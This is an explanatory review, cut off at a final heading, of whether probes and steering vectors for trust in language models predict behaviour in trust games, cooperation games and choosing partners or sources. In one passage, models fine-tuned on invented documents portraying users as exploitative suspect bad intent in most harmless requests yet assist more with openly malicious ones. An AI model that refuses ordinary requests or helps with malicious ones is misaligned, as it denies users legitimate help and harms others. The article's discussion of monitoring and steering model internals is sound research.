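# Do internal trust representations in language models predict how they behave in cooperative and trust-dependent tasks?

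## What is a trust representation, and what could it predict?

A trust representation is a pattern in the numbers a large language model computes as it processes text, one that varies with how far some party trusts another. Companies now run these models as agents that read email, buy things and pass work to other software. These agents often have to rely on information they can't check, such as a customer's account of what happened or another agent's report that a job is finished. If trust representations predict what a model will do when it has to rely on a partner, developers could monitor them for early warning of problems. If they also drive the behaviour, developers could adjust them to change it. But a pattern could exist without predicting or driving behaviour, and much of the difficulty in studying these patterns is deciding what "trust" means.

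### Trust and the decision to rely

Work on language models has adopted a definition of trust from management research. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as the willingness of one party, the trustor, to be vulnerable to the actions of another, the trustee. Being vulnerable means having something to lose. The trustor accepts this vulnerability because it expects the trustee to do a particular thing that matters to the trustor, whether or not it can monitor or control the trustee.

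Trust is distinct from perceived trustworthiness, which is what the trustor thinks of the trustee. Mayer and colleagues divided perceived trustworthiness into estimates of the trustee's ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is skill in a particular domain, so a firm may trust an analyst with its spreadsheets but not with an important customer. Benevolence is the trustee's wish to do good to this particular trustor, apart from any profit motive, as a mentor does for a protégé. Integrity is adherence to principles that the trustor finds acceptable, so a person who consistently puts profit above everything else does not qualify if the trustor rejects that principle. A trustee can rate high on some of these and low on others. For example, an employee may think her manager is highly skilled and principled but still not admit a mistake to him, because she sees no sign that he cares what happens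 to her.

A trustor may judge someone favourably on all three counts and still not rely on them. People differ in their general propensity to trust, so two trustors with the same opinion of someone may differ in how willing they are to depend on them. Being willing involves no risk until the trustor acts on it. In Mayer and colleagues' model, the trustor acts when trust exceeds the perceived risk of the situation, which covers possible gains and losses unrelated to the particular trustee. A supervisor whose opinion of an employee stays the same may therefore hand over a minor account but hold back a major one. Even a perfect measure of her opinion would mispredict one of these decisions unless the prediction also accounted for the stakes.

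Several other motives produce behaviour that looks like trust from the outside:

- **Cooperation.** An employee works smoothly with a colleague he distrusts, because a powerful manager would punish the colleague for any harm done to him. The example comes from Mayer and colleagues, and the employee in it runs hardly any risk.
- **Altruism.** Ashraf, Bohnet and Piankov (2006), in *Decomposing trust and trustworthiness*, recall that one of them stood at a supermarket checkout without her wallet and asked the stranger behind her for 20 dollars, which he lent. He may have expected the money back. He may also have simply enjoyed being kind.
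- **Risk tolerance.** A farmer who plants a crop gambles on the rain, and there is no other party whose conduct she could trust.
- **Obedience.** A clerk who hands the office keys to a visitor on her boss's orders may privately take the visitor for a thief.

Obedience and altruism are especially easy to mistake for trust in language models, because developers train these models to follow instructions and be helpful. A model may act on whatever a partner tells it without having formed a favourable estimate of that partner.

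### The trust game

Economists measure trust in the laboratory with the trust game, which Joyce Berg, John Dickhaut and Kevin McCabe introduced in 1995 under the name "investment game". A sender starts with 10 dollars and sends an amount *s* to an anonymous partner. The experimenter triples it. The partner then returns a share *r* of the tripled sum and may return nothing. The sender ends with

10 − *s* + 3*rs*

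dollars, which can also be written 10 + *s*(3*r* − 1). Each dollar sent brings back 3*r* dollars, so sending pays when *r* is above one third and loses money when it is below. If the sender sends all 10 dollars and the partner returns half of the 30, the sender ends with 15. If the partner returns a fifth, the sender ends with 6. A sender who cares only about expected money, and who thinks that the share returned will not depend on the amount sent, should therefore send everything if she expects *r* to exceed one third and nothing if she expects less. At exactly one third all amounts are equally good.

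In the original experiment, 30 of 32 senders sent something, and the average was 5.16 dollars, according to a university handbook's summary, EconPort's *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*. *Implications of Game Triads for Observations of Trust and Reciprocity* (Cox, 2000) reports that the average amount returned was 4.66 dollars, so the senders lost fifty cents on average. Textbook reasoning about selfish players predicts that senders would send nothing, because they would foresee that a partner who wants only money keeps everything. Both players would then forgo the gain from the tripling.

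The amount sent, *s*, reflects several motives, so it does not directly measure trust. Ashraf and colleagues ran the game with students in Russia, South Africa and the United States. On average, senders sent 45 of their 100 currency units, and partners returned 27 percent of what they received, less than the third that senders needed to break even. Of those who sent anything, only 36 percent expected to get back more than they had sent.

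Researchers can estimate the altruistic part by keeping the tripling but removing the partner's ability to return money, so that senders cannot expect repayment. *Trust Games and Beyond* (Alós-Ferrer and Farolfi, 2019) reviews a published experiment by Cox in which senders gave an average of $5.97 in the ordinary game and $3.63 when nothing could be returned. This suggests that people would have sent about three fifths of the money without any prospect of repayment. That share is not stable, since an earlier draft that Cox circulated in 2000 had averages of $6.00 and $5.81, a gap too small to count as evidence of trust.

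To separate trust from risk tolerance, *Investment and repayment in a trust game after ventromedial prefrontal damage* (2013), a study of patients with brain injuries, used a "risk game" with the same options and payoffs as the trust game but a random device in place of the partner. A device can lose the player's money but cannot betray anyone, and betrayal seems to matter in its own right. In one experiment that Alós-Ferrer and Farolfi discuss, people demanded better odds before relying on a person than before accepting an equivalent lottery. Another experiment, by Fetchenhauer and Dunning, found the reverse. When participants were told that 46 percent of partners would repay them, 54.3 percent trusted a partner, but only 28.6 percent took a lottery at the same odds. Fetchenhauer and Dunning attribute the different result to how the question was asked, since people may dislike openly signalling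 distrust. As Alós-Ferrer and Farolfi note, refusing to trust in this experiment also left the partner with nothing, and some participants may have been reluctant to do that. Because the gap between trusting a person and taking a lottery changed direction between experiments, a researcher cannot correct for risk by subtracting a fixed amount.

Studies differ on how well a sender's expectations of her partner predict the amount she sends. Ashraf and colleagues found that students' demographics, general attitudes to trust and attitudes to risk explained 15 percent of the variation in amounts sent, and that adding the share each sender expected back raised the figure to 58 percent. *The determinants of trust* (2024), which used large representative samples from six OECD countries, found that expected returns explained only a small part of the variation. The student result may somewhat overstate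 the role of expectations, because the students reported them alongside the amount they were sending and earned nothing for accuracy. Even for humans, who can be asked about their beliefs directly, the link between belief and choice ranges from weak to fairly strong, so we should not expect a trust representation in a model to predict every choice.

A trust representation should, though, respond to evidence about the partner. In *Trust learning in the repeated trust game*, Duncan, Sganzerla and colleagues (2025) found across 68 studies that when people play many rounds with the same partner, the share the partner returns is by far the strongest influence on how their trust changes. If a pattern in a model's internals didn't change while a partner repeatedly cheated, it would be a poor candidate for a representation of trust in that partner.

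### Reading and changing activations

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers for each token, called activations, which the next layer takes as input. GPT-J-6B, an older open model, has 28 layers and 4,096 activations per token in each layer. One can treat each list as a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions. A trust direction is an arrow in that space along which high-trust and low-trust cases differ.

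The simplest way to find a direction is to compare averages. Researchers collect two sets of texts that differ in the concept of interest, record the activations *h* at some layer, average them within each set and subtract:

*v* = mean of *h* over high-trust texts − mean of *h* over low-trust texts.

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) gives this recipe in general form. One can measure the concept in a new text with a probe, which is a simple classifier or regression on the activations. The most basic probe is a dot product, which multiplies each activation by the matching entry of the direction and adds up the results. A high score suggests high trust. To change the concept, one can steer the model by replacing *h* with *h* + α*v* while it runs, where α sets the strength and its sign sets whether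 trust goes up or down. Bigelow and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear exactly why such a crude operation works. One explanation, the linear representation hypothesis, is that training leads models to store concepts as directions.

Suppose a toy model has two activations. One tracks the partner's past conduct and the other tracks how politely the partner writes, but the researchers do not know this. Two texts about partners who kept their bargains produce the activations (3, 2) and (5, 2). Two texts about partners who broke them produce (1, 0) and (1, 2). The averages are (4, 2) and (1, 1), and the difference between them is *v* = (3, 1), so the probe's score is three times the conduct number plus the politeness number. The first two texts score 11 and 17, the other two score 3 and 5, and a cutoff of 9 separates the pairs. A new text at (2, 1) scores 7, which is on the distrusting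 side. Steering with α = 0.5 moves it to (3.5, 1.5), where it scores 12, on the trusting side.

### Decoding, predicting and causing

Results of this kind can be used to argue for three claims, each needing its own evidence. The first is that trust can be decoded, meaning that a probe can distinguish high-trust from low-trust cases. The second is that the decoded value predicts the model's choices in new cases. The third is that changing the value changes the choice.

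In the toy model, a probe can decode a partner's record correctly and still fail to predict what the model does. Suppose the later layers set the amount sent at 3 dollars times the politeness number and ignore conduct. An honest but curt partner at (5, 0) scores 15 on the probe, which correctly reflects the good record, but the model sends nothing. A polite cheat at (1, 2) scores only 5 and receives 6 dollars. Steering along *v* still increases the amount sent, because each unit of α adds 1 to the politeness number and so 3 dollars to the amount. An experimenter who saw only that result might conclude that the model sends more because it judges the partner more honest, when only the politeness number affects the amount. Real activation spaces have thousands of dimensions in which a probe direction can similarly include other features that affect behavior, and ruling them out takes further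 controls.

A probe can also predict a model's choices without reading the representation that causes them. If the later layers used another copy of the information about the partner's record, the probe's score would still forecast choices well, but changing the representation it reads would not affect them. Such a probe might be good enough for a developer who wants advance warning of the model's behavior, but it would be useless for controlling that behavior.

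Probes need to be tested on new cases because, with 4,096 numbers per token and a few hundred examples, a probe can fit almost any labelling of its training texts, including a meaningless one. What a probe measures also depends on its labels. A probe trained to separate honest partners from dishonest ones measures, at best, perceived trustworthiness. Training it on the model's own decisions about whether to rely on a partner may yield better predictions, but the probe will then also pick up whatever else influenced those decisions, such as altruism and obedience.

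### Whose trust?

A reader of *Othello* can understand that Othello trusts Iago without trusting Iago themselves. Language models are trained on many stories, so a direction that tracks trust between characters may likewise reflect an understanding of the characters' trust rather than the model's own trust in anyone.

Debnath, Cranefield and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of direction in *Evaluating LLM Alignment With Human Trust Models*. They gave GPT-J-6B one-line stories about two software engineers, Katherine and Alice, with 100 in which Katherine trusts Alice and 100 showing the opposite. Their trust vector is the difference between the model's average activations on the two sets. They built a separate vector for Alice's trust in Katherine, since one person can trust another without being trusted in return. GPT-J-6B only processes sentences about other people in this study, with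 no money at stake and no partner of its own. The vector therefore concerns the concept of trust, and the study doesn't test whether anything similar is active when a model must rely on someone itself.

Lasnier, Froger and colleagues (2026), in *TRUSTMI*, treat the model as the trustor. They apply the definition of Mayer and colleagues to an assistant and its user, without claiming anything about what the model experiences. The assistant accepts vulnerability when it acts on a user's statement that the assistant cannot verify. For example, a user might say they have backed up a disk and ask how to erase it. A trusting reply gives the instructions immediately, while a distrustful reply first tells the user to check the backup and then gives the same instructions. Both replies help the user, so distrust here is distinct from refusal. Lasnier and colleagues also warn that a steering effect alone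 would not show that trust has its own direction, separate from related concepts such as the tendency to agree with the user.

### Representation, stated trust and choice

A researcher can measure three things in a single trial of the trust game: the model's representation of trust, using a probe's score on its activations; its stated trust, using its answer to a question about how far it trusts the partner or how much it expects back; and its choice, which is the amount it sends. Suppose the probe's score is high and the model says it expects to get half of the tripled money back, but it sends only $2 of its $10. Given that expectation, its expected payoff is $11, while sending all $10 would have raised it to $15. A belief-action gap is the difference between what a model does and what its represented or stated beliefs imply it should do.

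Such a gap can arise even if the model reported its beliefs accurately and the probe worked. The recommendation to send everything applies to a sender who cares only about expected money. A cautious sender with the same beliefs might reasonably send 2 dollars. Before calling a choice inconsistent, researchers need independent evidence of how the model treats risk and how much it gives away when it can get nothing back.

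What people say about trust can also differ from how they act. Researchers have long used surveys to ask whether most people can be trusted or whether one can't be too careful. In several of the studies that Alós-Ferrer and Farolfi review, the answers were unrelated to how much people sent in the trust game, although other studies, some with representative samples, did find a link. In one well-known experiment, the answers correlated instead with how much people returned when they played the partner, so a question meant to measure trust in others may have measured the respondents' own trustworthiness.

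## How do language models act when a task depends on trust?

In the trust game, language models usually send money to strangers, sometimes more than the human average and sometimes less. These games are simulated, so the model reads the rules in a prompt and answers with a number, and no money changes hands. A trust representation would have to predict these answers, as well as which partner the model gives a task to and which source it believes. All the experiments below measure only outputs. In them, the models' behaviour often changes for reasons unrelated to the partner, which makes it hard to predict from any estimate of the partner.

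### Sending money to a stranger

Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behavior?*, made an early comparison between people and models that are now old, such as GPT-4 and Llama 2. They had GPT-4 write 53 characters, each with a name, age, gender, address, job and background. A model then played the sender as each character, writing out its beliefs, desires and intentions before naming an amount. GPT-4 sent $6.90 of its $10 on average, about a dollar more than the people in Cox's experiment.

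GPT-4 still sent $6.30 when the partner could not return anything, so the prospect of repayment accounts for only 60 cents of the transfer. For Cox's participants, the difference was $2.34. An earlier draft of the study, *Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behaviors?* (2024), gives averages for nine models, and GPT-4's 60 cents is the largest increase among them. Vicuna-7B, a small open model, sent $7.40 in both versions of the game. Three models sent more when repayment was impossible, including OpenAI's text-davinci-003, which sent $6.50 instead of $5.90. The prospect of repayment therefore added little to the average amount these models sent, perhaps because of training to be helpful or because the question asked how much the model would "give".

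GPT-4 did respond to some information about the partner. More of its characters chose to trust as the stated probability that the partner would cooperate rose. They were also more willing to rely on a partner than to take a lottery with the same odds. When the odds of a good outcome were 46 percent, 72 percent of characters relied on the partner and 21 percent took the lottery. Fetchenhauer and Dunning found a smaller gap in the same direction in people.

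The characters in Xie and colleagues' experiment seem to have raised the amounts sent. Ou, Eikmans and colleagues (2025), in *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning*, typed a similar game into the public web pages of ChatGPT-4, Claude and Google's Bard between November 2023 and January 2024. They either gave the model no character or told it to play a selfish or an unselfish person. This instruction changed the responses more than switching the model or the version of the game did. GPT-4's median character in Xie and colleagues' experiment sent 70 percent of its money, which is close to what ChatGPT-4 sent in the unselfish role and well above what it sent with no role. Ou and colleagues had each model play both sides of 30 games in a single query, so their 600 to 700 responses per condition are probably not fully independent.

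Details about the partner had smaller effects. In Xie and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4 sent 55 cents more than usual to a woman and 21 cents less to a man. Vicuna-33B sent 84 cents less than usual to another AI agent. An instruction not to trust the other player lowered the amount most models sent, while an instruction to trust the other player had less effect.

### Learning from a partner's record

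In a repeated game, the model can see how its partner has behaved, so a sensible sender would adjust how much it sends. *Reasoning and the Trusting Behavior of DeepSeek and GPT* (Li, Sedoc and Sundararajan, 2025) paired models for ten rounds with a simple program that always returned the same share of the tripled money, either none, half or all of it. Before each round, the prompt included the number of rounds left and the partner's average return. It also gave the model a goal of maximising profit, being helpful or seeking risk.

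Li and colleagues scored each model by dividing the money it ended with by the most it could have earned if it had known the program's rule in advance. That maximum is $100 if the program returns nothing, $150 if it returns half and $300 if it returns everything.

| Model and goal | Program returns nothing | Program returns half | Program returns everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, maximise profit | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.40 |
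| o3-mini, be helpful | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| o3-mini, seek risk | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1, maximise profit | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| DeepSeek-R1, be helpful | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| DeepSeek-R1, seek risk | 0.57 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

A model that never sends anything ends with $100 against every program, which gives scores of 1.00, 0.67 and 0.33. With the profit goal, OpenAI's o1-mini got exactly these scores and o3-mini came close. o1-mini's written reasoning treated the task as a one-shot game, in which a selfish partner would keep everything. A sender that starts at zero also gets no evidence of how the partner would respond. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning raised the same textbook argument but then proposed sending a small amount first as a test.

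With the risk goal, o3-mini went to the opposite extreme. It scored zero against the program that returned nothing, which means it sent practically all its money in every round, even though the prompt showed that the partner had never paid anything back. With the helpful goal, it lost only about $8 of its $100 to the same program, so it could evidently use the record, but whether it did depended on the goal. Under the risk goal, predictions based on the model's internal representation of the partner as a cheat would have been wrong for every transfer, even if that representation were perfectly accurate.

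More evidence that a partner returns little can also lead a model to send that partner more. Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026), in *Social Priors*, trained copies of Qwen3-32B, an open model, on about 12,000 invented documents each. One set of documents described people who use AI as mostly trying to help others, and another described them as mostly exploiting others. They call the resulting models prosocial and antisocial, after the users in the documents. When a prompt showed three past exchanges in which a partner had returned little, both kinds of model sent nothing. When it showed those three followed by seven more like them, the antisocial models sent 8 cents on average but the prosocial models sent $4.30.

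The antisocial models were more cautious with people than with a random device. They sent $7.19 when a device with the same bad record as the person decided how much to return. The result held only partly for a second open model, OLMo-3.1-32B. Its antisocial version also sent more to the device than to the person ($3.50 against $1.50), but its prosocial version sent the device even more.

Newer models are not clearly better at adapting to a partner. *Interactive Benchmarks* (2026) describes a tournament it calls a trust game, although the players choose between cooperating and defecting and send no money. Only two models, Qwen3-max and GPT-5-mini, earned more per round than a fixed rule that cooperates until the opponent defects and then defects for the rest of the match.

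### What models expect of others

*Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games* (Yan, Zhu and Zhu, 2026) measures 20 models' expectations of repayment separately from the amounts they send. Each model is given five past transactions between other players and predicts what fraction of the money the next receiver will return. A program then generates five new transactions in which receivers return about that fraction, the model predicts again, and the cycle repeats. Because each step provides so little evidence, the starting point stops mattering, typically within 20 steps, and the predictions settle around the model's default expectation. The mathematical argument for this assumes that the model is a Bayesian learner.

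Receivers in human experiments return 37.2 percent on average. GPT-4.1's expectations came closest to the human distribution, while GPT-5.2 and Grok-4.1-Fast expected lower returns. Senders break even when receivers return one third, so a small difference can turn a gain into a loss. Each dollar sent earns about 12 cents at 37.2 percent and loses 10 cents at 30 percent. Answers from Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.1-70B formed two clusters, so an average would not describe either cluster.

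Yan and colleagues prompted the models to act as a researcher predicting what strangers would do, and did not measure how much the models themselves would send. They compared the elicited expectations with the amounts GPT-4.1 returned when it played the receiver. The correlation was 0.82, but a calculation that treated every return share as equally likely beforehand reached 0.79, so the elicited expectations added little. The returned amounts also don't measure trust, because a receiver does not have to trust anyone.

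### Choosing a partner or a source

*Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (Choi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how models choose which peer to rely on. A model delegated 50 arithmetic questions, one at a time, to either of two peers. One peer answered correctly 60 percent of the time and the other 50 percent. The model did not know these rates, but before each choice it saw how often it had picked each peer and how well each had done. Over 30 runs, Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4 and GPT-5 tended to settle on one peer within the first few questions, often the less accurate one, and stay with it to the end.

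Some of these mistakes are due to chance. If a model gave 25 questions to each peer, the standard error of the difference between their success rates would be about 14 percentage points, which is larger than the true gap of 10. The worse peer would match or beat the better one in more than a quarter of runs. But chance does not explain why the models stopped testing so early. A standard algorithm that gives a bonus to peers with few trials kept testing both and mostly ended up choosing the better one. In a more complex task, Choi and colleagues told models to balance testing peers with using what they had learned, but the models often did worse than if they had picked peers at random.

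Early commitment to one peer makes it harder to interpret predictions of these choices from a representation of the peers. By the fortieth question, the prompt contains a record of the model picking the same peer nearly every time. The model may keep choosing that peer because of the peer's success rate or because it is repeating its own earlier choices. A probe that correctly predicts the choice could be detecting either the success rate or the repetition.

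Models also favour some sources for reasons unrelated to their track record in the task. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) reports that a model's preference for a source can completely override the content, and that simple instructions often fail to remove it. The strength and direction of the preference vary with the model, the situation and how the prompt presents the source.

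Descriptions of a person's character also influence models. *A closer look at how large language models trust humans* (2025) presented simulated people as high or low in competence, benevolence and integrity, which closely match the three parts of trustworthiness in Mayer and colleagues' model. Models and human participants then made decisions such as how much to lend someone or how many hours of babysitting to assign them. In most scenarios, both groups made more favourable decisions about people with higher competence and integrity. Benevolence influenced models more than it influenced human participants, although some models made less favourable loan or donation decisions about more benevolent people when competence and integrity were equal. A single trust direction may therefore combine several estimates that a model weighs differently across tasks.

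### Do models act on the beliefs they state?

*Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?* (Mannekote, Davies and colleagues, 2025) compared what a model predicts about its characters with what it does when it plays them. The researchers tested Gemma 2 27B and two sizes of Llama 3.1 with 50 characters who differed in attributes such as age, education and openness to experience. The model first ranked the groups within an attribute, such as age groups, by how trusting it expected them to be. It then played the sender in the trust game as each character, and the researchers ranked the same groups by the average amount they sent. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings is 1 when they agree completely, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. The table gives the median over nine attributes for three ways of asking.

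| What the model did first | Gemma 2 27B | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked groups by trust, without the game's rules | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.80 |
| Ranked groups by trust, after reading the rules | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Predicted the dollars each group would send | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.00 |

Showing the models the rules first did not improve the agreement between their predictions and their play, and halved it for two models. The correlations also varied widely around the medians. All three models predicted the right order for openness every time. For age, Llama 3.1 70B's ranking was the exact reverse of its play when it had not seen the rules, but matched perfectly when it predicted dollars. Most attributes have few values, so the correlations can change sharply. US citizenship, for example, has two values, so its correlation can only be 1 or −1.

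Mannekote and colleagues also measured how strongly each attribute affected the amounts, using the share of variation it accounts for. When the models predicted dollars, they got the direction of openness's effect right but greatly overstated its size, by about 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Putting a model's own stated beliefs into the prompt before it played had mixed results. Agreement between beliefs and play rose from 0.50 to 0.80 for the larger Llama and from 0.40 to 1.00 for the smaller one, but fell from 0.40 to zero for Gemma. The researchers then inserted slightly altered rankings that correlated at 0.80 with the originals. The models' play correlated with these altered rankings at only 0.30 for the larger Llama, 0.08 for Gemma and −0.14 for the smaller Llama. In a separate test, the models forecast their own transfers up to six rounds ahead against a partner who returned a fixed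 sum. Their errors mostly grew as they forecast further ahead.

The beliefs in this study are about the characters, such as whether older people are more trusting. The mismatch shows that these models predict their own role-play poorly. It doesn't show whether a model acts on its estimate of a partner, because the researchers did not ask what the partner would return.

Kumar and colleagues asked each model, in a separate call, to estimate how much it would get back if it sent all $10. When the partner was an AI user with ten generous exchanges on record, the prosocial and antisocial models both estimated about $15, so they should have expected to profit from sending everything. The prosocial models sent about $8.60 and the antisocial models $3.70. OLMo's antisocial version expected slightly more back than its prosocial version ($13.20 against $12.60) but sent a stranger about a third as much.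 Altruism could explain part of the difference in amounts sent, because prosocial models also gave AI users more on average when nothing could come back. A model may also make one forecast when asked for it and a different one, or none, when it chooses how much to send.

The antisocial models also responded inconsistently to ordinary requests. They attributed bad intent to 78 percent of harmless requests, compared with at most 2 percent for the other models. Yet they helped more with openly malicious requests than the original model did, scoring 0.27 against 0.03 on a scale where 1 is full assistance.

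Evidence on more recent commercial models comes mostly from cooperation games. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) tested five such models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna. In the game, six players start with 40 units each and can put up to 4 into a shared pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool ends below 120, a catastrophe destroys everyone's remaining units with a known probability. No player can reach 120 alone, so contributing makes sense only for a player who expects others to contribute too.

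At a 10 percent risk, players keep an expected 36 units each if nobody contributes, and 20 if they share the target equally. In separate calls, several models correctly picked the better option as the risk changed, but their contributions stayed about the same. When five scripted partners never contributed, no model cut its own contributions to zero. The original prompt did not state the player's goal. With no risk, most models contributed less when told that only their own payoff mattered, but removing the moral language did not have this effect. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (Lu, Dhanda and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar tendency in GPT-4o, which cooperated too much in economic games and responded little to payoffs.

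Stated trust can also differ between models that do equally well. In *When Agents Lie* (2026), groups of GPT-5.2 and groups of Claude Opus 4.6 both earned an average of 2.00 in the Diners game, but their average trust ratings were 1.17 and 2.58, respectively. In another game, Weakest Link, the groups that reported more trust also earned more. Claude groups averaged a rating of 4.99 and earned 5.00, while GPT-5.2 groups averaged 3.74 and earned 0.62. However, the high trust may have resulted from the groups' success rather than caused it.

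### Predicting unstable behaviour

The story used to describe a game can affect how a language model plays as much as the game itself. In *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models*, Dong, Kunievsky and Evans (2026) created 40 descriptions of each of seven economic games, changing the setting and style but keeping the payoffs the same. They used some of the descriptions to fit a formula that predicts a model's choices from the payoffs, then applied it to a description they had left out. They compared its predictions with those of a formula fitted to the left-out description. Their measure of the difference runs from 0, when the two formulas are interchangeable, to 1.

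The measure averaged 0.05 for choices between lotteries and 0.53 for the trust game, which tied with the dictator game for the highest of the seven. It reflects the worst case, so typical prediction errors may be smaller, and it was calculated from only four models, all fairly weak, such as GPT-4.1-nano and Llama 3.1 8B. Still, the much lower average for lotteries suggests that wording matters most when the choice involves another person.

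Reasoning does not reliably remove the effect. Step-by-step reasoning lowered the trust-game figure by 8 percent on average but raised it by 38 percent for Llama 3.1 8B. Dong and colleagues found more stable behaviour in DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason, but did not test it on the trust game. In Xie and colleagues' experiment, step-by-step reasoning changed GPT-4's average transfer by only 2 cents.

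This instability makes it easy to overrate a probe. Suppose half of the prompts tell a model to play a selfish person and half tell it to play an unselfish one. A probe could predict the amounts well by detecting which instruction the prompt contains, without using any information about the partner. To rule this out, researchers can compare the probe with a simple predictor that uses only the instruction, and check whether the probe also predicts differences among prompts with the same instruction. They should also test the probe on new descriptions of the game.

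Random sampling also limits how well a probe can predict a model's choice. Models usually pick each word of an answer partly at random, so the same prompt can lead to a transfer of $4 on one run and $7 on another. The activations at the end of the prompt are the same in both runs, so a probe applied there can predict the average amount but not the individual choice. If the model writes out its reasoning first, the activations differ between runs, and a probe applied after the reasoning can predict the choice better. But by then the text may already state the amount, and the probe may only be detecting that stated decision.

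## Can trust be read from a model's activations?

Simple probes can read information about trust from a model's activations. However, the two studies that looked for trust itself examined other people's trust, one a fictional engineer's trust in her colleague and the other readers' trust in a product review. Other studies have looked at sources and agents that the model itself might rely on, but some of the information they found seems to have little effect on what the model does.

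### Trust between two characters

Debnath and colleagues tested which theory of trust best fits GPT-J-6B, a model released in 2021. Besides their vector for Katherine's trust in Alice, they built vectors for 20 concepts that theorists connect with trust, such as competence and honesty. GPT-4o wrote 200 one-line stories for each concept, half showing the concept and half showing its opposite. In the stories for willingness, for example, Alice is either willing or unwilling to help Katherine with her work. The researchers derived each vector as they had the trust vector, averaging over all the tokens of each story and over all 28 layers.

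They compared the trust vector with each of the others using cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

The 20 concepts come from five theories. Marsh (1994) treated trust as the probability that the other party will help or at least do no harm. A computer program can update this probability with experience. McAllister (1995) distinguished trust based on evidence of reliability and competence from trust based on emotional bonds. McKnight and colleagues (1998) attributed people's trust in someone they have just met to a general disposition to trust, the protection of rules and institutions, and first beliefs about the person. Castelfranchi and Falcone described trust as a mental state made up of beliefs about whether the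 other party is competent, willing and predictable. The fifth theory is by Mayer and colleagues.

To set a threshold for high similarity, the researchers compared 60 vectors for general attitudes such as happiness, jealousy and fear. They chose 0.6 because about a fifth of the pairs scored above it. The last column of the table shows each average recalculated without the concepts of risk and benevolence.

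| Theory | Concepts compared | Average similarity to trust | Concepts above 0.6 | Average without risk and benevolence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Castelfranchi and Falcone | 10 | 0.73 | 8 | 0.73 |
| Marsh | 9 | 0.70 | 7 | 0.70 |
| McAllister | 5 | 0.67 | 4 | 0.67 |
| McKnight | 6 | 0.66 | 5 | 0.83 |
| Mayer | 9 | 0.45 | 5 | 0.72 |

Debnath and colleagues conclude that GPT-J's representation of trust is closest to the theory of Castelfranchi and Falcone. But the ranking is fragile. Mayer's theory comes last mainly because risk scores −0.85 and benevolence −0.14. Without those two concepts, it nearly ties with the leader, and McKnight's theory moves into first place. Counting the concepts that score above 0.6 favours theories with more concepts. McKnight's theory already has the highest share above 0.6, with five out of six. The study also lists reliability among Marsh's concepts but averages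 in performance instead. Using reliability would raise his theory's score from 0.70 to 0.71.

The theories also share many concepts. Confidence, which has the highest similarity at 0.92, counts towards four of the five averages. And an average of similarities cannot show whether GPT-J represents the relationships between a theory's concepts, such as the comparison between trust and perceived risk in Mayer's theory.

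### What the similarity scores can show

Many of the high scores could come from something much broader than trust. The stories for trust, cooperation, honesty and responsibility all contrast colleagues who behave well with colleagues who behave badly. Suppose that every vector is the sum of a shared part, which separates good conduct from bad, and a part of its own that is at right angles to everything else. If the shared part has length *a* and the other part has length *b*, the cosine similarity between any two vectors is

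*a*² / (*a*² + *b*²).

If two concept vectors share a part three times as long as the rest of each vector, their similarity is 0.9 even if the concepts have nothing else in common. A similarity above the 0.6 threshold could therefore come from the shared part alone. Of the 60 vectors used to set that threshold, half represent positive attitudes and half negative ones. If every pair above 0.6 combines two positive attitudes or two negative ones, then about 40 percent of all positive-positive and negative-negative pairs pass the threshold, and it would not be remarkable for trust and another positive concept to pass it too.

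The two negative scores don't fit this explanation well. In the benevolence stories, Alice either kindly helps Katherine or deliberately causes her trouble. No stories in the study contrast good and bad conduct more clearly, so benevolence should score very high, but it scores −0.14. Willingness, whose stories also show Alice helping Katherine or failing to, scores 0.89. In the risk stories, Katherine is or isn't willing to take a risk to help Alice, and the resulting vector points almost directly away from trust.

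Debnath and colleagues suggest that GPT-J does not associate these concepts with trust in the way Mayer's theory does. The wording of the stories could also explain the negative scores. Stories about taking a risk probably mention danger more often than stories about avoiding one, so a contrast between threatening and reassuring language might explain the score for risk. It would not explain the score for benevolence, but averaging over every token also captures incidental differences, such as which character a story mentions first. In the study's example for willingness, the positive story opens with Alice and the negative one with Katherine. Repeating the measurement with differently worded stories would show whether the negative scores persist.

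Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, checked directly whether an endorsement direction tracks emotional tone. This direction separates prompts in which a verified source endorses an answer from prompts without an endorsement. They compared it with separate directions for how positive and how emotionally intense words are, and its cosine similarity with either was about 0.10 at most.

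Their study also shows that very similar directions can affect a model's behavior differently. The directions for endorsement by a source and endorsement by the user had similarities of about 0.90 or more. Yet in three models, removing the source direction reduced agreement with wrong sources far more than removing the user direction did. A similarity of 0.85 between trust and competence in GPT-J therefore doesn't show that the model would treat the two alike.

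If we take the GPT-J scores at face value, the trust vector reflects how trustworthy Alice seems more than trust itself, meaning a willingness to be exposed to harm from her. Alice's ability, competence, reliability and honesty score between 0.74 and 0.86. Katherine's dependence on Alice scores only 0.18, and her willingness to take a risk for Alice has the most negative score. GPT-J made no decisions that could be used to test whether the vector predicts behavior.

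### Reviews that readers trust

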